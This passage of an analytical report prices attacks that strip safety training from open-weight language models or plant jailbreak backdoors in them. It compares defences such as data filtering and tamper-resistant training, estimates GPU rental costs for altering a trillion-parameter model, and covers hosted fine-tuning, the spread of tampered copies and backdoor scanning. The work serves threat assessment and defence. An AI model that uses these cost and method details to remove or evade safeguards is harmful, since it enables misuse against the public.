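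The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours. It is unclear whether that was the time for each of four runs or for all four together, which would make one run about 8.5 GPU-hours. The formula for training computation doesn't settle this, because it gives 35 GPU-hours at 10¹⁴ useful operations a second but several times fewer at the higher speeds an H200 can reach. An attacker could spend $9 to $68 on a run and still fail.

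O'Brien and colleagues expect the bottleneck to be data rather than that sum, since anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. The collection they used for the attack, together with its tests, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. They suggest that an attacker might need to find experts and spend tens of thousands of dollars to assemble good material on a truly dangerous subject. In the GPT-4 experiment, by contrast, a student could write the prompts in a day. Their view remains a conjecture, because nobody has worked out how the quality of such a dataset affects the success of the attack. The $200,000 collection was also available to researchers who applied for it.

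Filtering also covers less than refusals do. It keeps out specific knowledge but seems not to prevent a general willingness to comply. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and found them not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool. Adding a second safeguard, circuit breaking, helped with that, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. The tests used multiple-choice or closely related questions on models without instruction training, so they measure whether a model knows certain facts but not how much practical help it could give.

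Filtering accounted for less than 1% of the computation used in training. The full run occupied a cluster of 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or at most 2,880 GPU-hours. That is far more than an attacker's 34 GPU-hours, but the developer only has to filter once to protect the model against every attacker who lacks the data. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help with models that are already public.

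*Token Buncher* reports a stronger result for tamper-resistant training, at least against reinforcement learning. The defence makes a model's answers to harmful requests vary very little, so reinforcement learning has few alternatives to select from. It also adds a mechanism that degrades the model if someone attempts this training anyway. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, harmful replies stayed below 2% after 500 training steps. The standard 100-step attack took 1.67 GPU-hours, so 500 steps should take about 8.4. The defence also kept harmful replies below 1% against a triggered version of the attack modelled on Rando and Tramèr's backdoor.

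| Defence | What the attacker tried | GPU-hours | Cost at $1 to $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tamper-resistant training | Several hundred steps, enough to undo it | about 1 | $1 to $2 |
| *Token Buncher* | 500 steps of reinforcement learning, without success | 8.4 | $8 to $17 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, without success | 8.5 to 34 | $9 to $68 |

The last two rows are lower limits, since the researchers stopped before the defences failed. They also depend on which attacks were tested. When the attack used training prompts unlike those the defence had prepared for, the harmful rate on the *Token Buncher* model rose to about 14%, until the researchers added some of those prompts to the defence. They acknowledge that an attacker who uses ordinary fine-tuning can still get a harmful tone out of the model, but this makes it less capable. That may deter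 a private user, because a harmful model that can't reason is of little use.

Later work found simpler ways to get around defences against fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that current safeguards leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in the model, where attacks without fine-tuning can still reach it. The number of fine-tuning steps a defence withstands therefore doesn't measure how much effort these attacks take. The paper proposes safety training that takes one of these attacks into account, and reports that it makes both that attack and fine-tuning less successful. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common test for such claims, with nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences.

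A defence that makes safety training more expensive to remove protects a model only until one attacker pays the higher price and shares the result. Volkov points out that this result can be a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone with a copy of the same model can attach to it immediately. The same limit applies whether the defence raises the price from 50 cents to $70 or even to tens of thousands of dollars for data.

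## One person and a trillion-parameter model: what still limits an individual

Most of the attacks priced so far targeted models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The largest model researchers attacked on their own hardware had 70 billion. The strongest open-weight model of late 2026 has 2.8 trillion, forty times as many. An individual who wants to alter it faces different costs.

### The strongest open models

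The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks it first on a general capability index, with 341 points against 327 for Tencent's Hy4. The scores in the table come from a second index, in Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a Chinese-language list that also covers smaller models. All but the last model in the table are mixtures of experts, so the table also gives the active parameters, which are those used to process a single token. The last column gives the size of the weights at half a byte per parameter.

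| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Intelligence Index | Weights at 4 bits (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 | 104 | 46 | 1,400 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 | 16 | 33 | 276 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 | 40 | 32 | 377 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,000 | 42 | 30 | 500 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 | 27 | 20 | 14 |

The licence does not stop an individual from modifying the strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, anyone may use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. The licence's special conditions apply only to companies with large revenues or very large numbers of users.

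### How far they trail closed models

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capability index was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A September report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla based this on the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. It campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. Both estimates predate Kimi K3.1 Pro.

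The gap may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. But the private tests may overstate the gap, because testers sometimes run open models through outside hosts, whose copies may perform worse than the originals.

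For judging misuse, the gap between open and closed models on dangerous tasks matters more than the gap on general ones. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), found that on cyber tasks, recent open models match closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But a few months can mean a large difference in ability while closed models are improving quickly. In July, the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged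 76.2%.

Moonshot says it deliberately kept K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and the reinforcement-learning tasks. On Moonshot's own test, the released model scored 81%, and a similar version without these precautions scored 90.5%. This is a mild form of the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested on biological threats. Removing a model's safety training can't bring back what the model never learned, but here the filtering reduced the measured ability by only about a tenth. There is no independent check of either score.

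### An attacker inherits the ability

None of the attacks in the earlier sections made a model more capable. The attacker downloads a model that the developer has already paid to train and changes when it will use its abilities.

The two costs are easiest to compare on an older model, Kimi K2, because NVIDIA lists the size of Kimi K3's training data as undisclosed. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* reports that Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters count towards the computation in a mixture of experts, so the formula from the first section gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is about 8.3 million GPU-hours.

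PJBACK, the persistent backdoor of Zhang and colleagues, used at most 900,000 tokens of training data. On the same assumption, training Kimi K2 on that much text takes 29 minutes, even if every active weight changes. Pretraining Kimi K2 took 17 million times as much computation.

The only published figure for the developer's costs is weak. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* cites a CNBC report, based on one unnamed source, that training cost about $4.6 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, that pays for 2.3 million hours, which would require about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each processor. A well-run cluster of recent processors can reach that speed, so the figure is believable for a single successful run, but it would not also cover salaries, data or failed experiments.

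The price of an attack is therefore a poor measure of the danger. If a developer spends ten times as much on its next model and publishes the weights, the attacker gets a better model and pays little more to alter it. But the attacker still depends on what the developer taught the model, because 193 examples can't add any chemistry or hacking knowledge that the developer left out.

### Memory sets the hourly price

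A trillion parameters take 1 terabyte of memory at 8 bits (one byte) each, or half a terabyte at 4 bits. The attacker needs that much memory just to run the model, whether to fine-tune it, edit it or only ask it questions.

Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights. At 4 bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 terabytes. The published files take 1.56 terabytes because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and some parts of the model keep a higher precision. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) gives the same size for K3.1 Pro and reports running it on one server with eight Nvidia B300s, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 2.3 terabytes together. Running the model on older cards takes more of them. Hyperstack, another cloud company, used 32 H100s for Kimi K3.

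The table lists prices for both options. The advertised medians come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026). The other market prices come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) and *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Hardware and price measure | Per GPU-hour | Whole set per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s, advertised median, early November | $9.32 | $75 |
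| 8 B300s, implied market price, late November | $10.85 | $87 |
| 32 H100s, advertised median, early November | $3.92 | $125 |
| 32 H100s, transaction index, mid-October | $2.74 | $88 |
| 32 H100s, Hyperstack's price for interruptible use | $2.00 | $64 |

An individual can pay any of these rates for an afternoon by credit card. Finding the hardware may be harder, since Sarı could confirm only 10% of B300 listings as available. That figure is based on catalogue entries rather than individual GPUs, and many of the other entries have no stock information.

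The earlier estimates assumed $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, which is still about right for an A100, now at a median of $1.94. But at the H200's November median of $4.61, the 76-hour search that Muhamed and colleagues priced at $75 to $150 would cost about $350. The earlier estimates can therefore be several times too low for newer cards, though most of the costs remain small.

### What is left of editing's advantage

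On a small model, JailbreakEdit's reported edit was nearly fifty times as fast as the PJBACK fine-tuning run. But on a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an attacker using either method has to rent the same server, download the same files and run the same tests. The table estimates one session on eight B300s at $75 an hour. It assumes a 10-gigabit connection and 200 short test replies that take 33 minutes, as in the section on JailbreakEdit.

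| Part of the session | Editing | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading 1.56 terabytes | 21 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Changing the model | 1 minute | 8 to 39 minutes |
| Testing | 33 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Total | 55 minutes ($68) | 62 to 93 minutes ($77 to $116) |

The one minute for editing comes from DualEdit's tests on models with at most 13 billion parameters, so it favours editing. The fine-tuning time assumes PJBACK's amount of data and LoRA's 4N operations per token, split evenly across the eight cards. Its upper end allows for a program five times slower than the formula suggests, as in Gupta and colleagues' measurements. Even with these assumptions, editing saves only $9 to $48. On an ordinary 1-gigabit connection, the download alone would take three and a half hours, and the choice of method would barely change the total.

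Editing probably takes more setup as well. Hyperstack notes that Kimi K3 sends each token through 16 of 896 experts. An average expert therefore sees one token in 56, so collecting a given number of keys for it takes 56 times as much text as in a model where every token passes through the same matrix. An expert's keys may be shorter than an ordinary layer's, which would reduce the number needed. Storing weights at 4 bits also makes editing harder, because each weight can take only sixteen values before scaling, and rounding may erase a small edit. LoRA avoids this problem by keeping its added weights separate.

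This arithmetic doesn't show that either attack works at this size, and the published tests of both used much smaller models. One failed attempt would cost more than the difference between the two columns.

Fine-tuning every weight is the only method that needs more memory than most people can get. At the 12 bytes per parameter from the first section, 2.8 trillion parameters need 33.6 terabytes, or at least 117 B300s. Renting them costs about $1,090 an hour, assuming a provider will rent that many connected cards to a private customer.

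### The bill for using the model

A private user who removes the safety training from Kimi K3.1 Pro has to keep paying $75 an hour to run the altered model. A month of continuous use costs about $54,000.

Ordinary users don't pay for a whole server because a hosting company spreads its cost over many customers. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens. Someone who rents eight B300s for a single conversation at 30 tokens a second gets 108,000 tokens an hour, at about $690 per million. Running many requests at once would greatly reduce this, but a lone user seldom has that many. Altering the weights means giving up the shared service, unless a host agrees to run the altered copy.

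Smaller models are much cheaper to use but score lower on the index. At 4 bits per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 takes about 14 gigabytes and fits on an RTX 4090, a gaming card that rents for a median of $0.48 an hour. It scores 20, compared with 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla found a similar trade-off in September on an earlier version of the index. The best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one card scored about 23 below. Mozilla describes Kimi K3 as open but says most people who have a copy can't run it.

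This limit is already weakening. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 180 billion parameters, which take up 90 gigabytes at 4 bits and fit on one H200, rented for under $5 an hour. It scores 320 on Artificial Analysis' general index, one point below the trillion-parameter MiMo-V2.6-Pro and 21 below Kimi K3.1 Pro. If that index is a fair guide, someone willing to use a model slightly weaker than the best open one could already do without the expensive server.

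### Hosted fine-tuning

A paid fine-tuning service removes the memory problem. The provider can keep one copy of the original weights loaded and train a separate set of LoRA weights for each customer, so no customer has to rent a whole server. If a provider charged Moonshot's output-token price for training tokens, training on PJBACK's 900,000 tokens would cost $9.

Muhamed and colleagues used such a service, Tinker, to attack the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5. Tinker's customers can submit training data and test the result, but they can't see the model's internals. The researchers' search found a training set that worked 72% of the time, while the best of 200 random sets worked 46% of the time. Each run took about three times as much processor time as their small runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. This roughly matches the formula, since Kimi-K2.5 has four times as many active parameters,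 though the two experiments also used different data and settings.

This doesn't show that a jailbreak backdoor would succeed on the same service, because the poisoned examples only taught the model to refuse and contained nothing dangerous. To plant a jailbreak backdoor, a customer normally has to send the provider examples of harmful requests and harmful answers, which the provider can read.

Providers of hosted fine-tuning can screen the training data, test the tuned model before the customer uses it, monitor that use and close the account. OpenAI introduced some filtering after Zhan and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4. Providers also usually have a payment record for each customer. An attacker who rents bare processors faces fewer of these checks, because the rental company doesn't normally inspect what a customer trains. Hosted fine-tuning costs less but carries a higher risk of discovery.

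### Getting other people to use a tampered model

For an attacker who wants victims, planting the backdoor is the cheap part. Someone then has to choose the tampered copy over the original.

The best-known demonstration used model editing. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security used ROME to edit GPT-J so that it gave a false answer about the first moon landing. It then uploaded the model to the sharing site Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of EleutherAI, the original developer. The experiment, which the company announced itself, showed that an edited model can sit on a public site looking like the real one. But the planted behaviour was one false fact, and a lookalike name is little evidence of how many people would have used the model.

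Other malicious uploads have attacked the user's computer instead. In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred models on Hugging Face whose files could run harmful code when someone loaded them. A malware scan can find such code, but not a jailbreak backdoor, which consists of ordinary numbers in the weights.

It is hard to get people to use a tampered copy of a well-known model because the genuine one is free and easy to reach. Many developers never download weights and instead send their requests to a host. Artificial Analysis lists 18 companies that host Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes such requests on to hosts, were open-weight. A tampered copy has to compete with all of these hosted models, and a customer of an established host won't come across it by accident.

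However, altered copies aren't suspicious in themselves, because people routinely publish conversions and fine-tuned versions of popular models. Hugging Face, for example, carries a version of Kimi K3 that NVIDIA converted to a different 4-bit format. A user who accepted only files matching the developer's would have to reject all of these. The attacker's best prospects are probably smaller models, which many more people have the hardware to run and which have many more unofficial copies, though they also contain the smallest amount of dangerous knowledge to unlock.

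An attacker has one economic reason to plant a backdoor, which is that a company hosting the model pays for the server while the attacker sends it harmful requests. But the company may keep records of those requests and put filters in front of the model. Such filters made edited backdoors much less reliable in Yin and colleagues' tests, and they work even if nobody has found the backdoor.

### What it costs to look for a backdoor

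The check that takes the least computing compares the suspect weights with the originals. Comparing two copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro means reading about 3.1 terabytes, which takes under an hour at one gigabyte a second and needs no graphics processor. This shows whether the weights have changed, but any legitimate fine-tuning changes them too. A clean original also helps with repair, because the automatic method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses one as a reference.

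Searching for an unknown trigger costs much more. Suppose the trigger is one word out of 100,000, and a defender tries each word in ten prompts of 100 tokens, for a total of 100 million tokens. By the formula for a forward pass, this takes 4.4 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, or about $17 on an H100, and 58 GPU-hours for Kimi K3.1 Pro, or about $540 on B300s. If the trigger is a combination of two words, both costs rise by a factor of 100,000, to about $1.7 million and $54 million, which few defenders could pay.

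Practical scanners therefore look for indirect signs. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published by Microsoft researchers in February 2026, describes a scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. It tries to extract those examples and reconstruct the trigger from them. The scanner runs the model without training it, and requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works best on backdoors with a fixed output, so a jailbreak backdoor, which gives a different answer each time, is harder for it to detect.

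A determined attacker can push up the defender's costs. Zhang and colleagues' redesigned backdoor evaded one scanner and took no longer to train than the original, though a different scanner might have caught it. A large model-sharing site would have to pay to scan every upload, while the attacker pays for one training run.

### Is one person a serious threat?

The main reason for worry is how little an attacker has to add. A session on the largest open model costs tens or hundreds of dollars, and one on a smaller model costs less. If open models stay four to eight months behind closed ones, the abilities closed models have today will reach downloadable models during 2027, and no company will be able to withdraw access to those or see the requests. One competent person can alter a model for many others to use, as happened with Llama 3 70B. Better coding models may also reduce the skill an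 attacker needs, since they can write and repair training programs. Moonshot claims 65.7% for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

However, a model that agrees to everything is still limited by what it knows. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on the joint cyber assessment, which suggests that open models were still well behind the best closed ones at hacking in July, and Moonshot says it held back the next version. A novice may not be able to tell whether a dangerous answer is correct, or to act on it. An attacker who plants a backdoor also has to attract users and avoid detection, and cheaper computing doesn't help with either.

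These arguments mostly concern different people. For the private user, the computing cost of removing refusals is no longer a serious barrier, and the danger depends on what the best affordable open model can do. The danger grows with each stronger release, even if nobody improves the attacks. An attacker who needs other people to trust a tampered model is in a weaker position, because the minutes or dollars that a better editing method saves were never the main obstacle.
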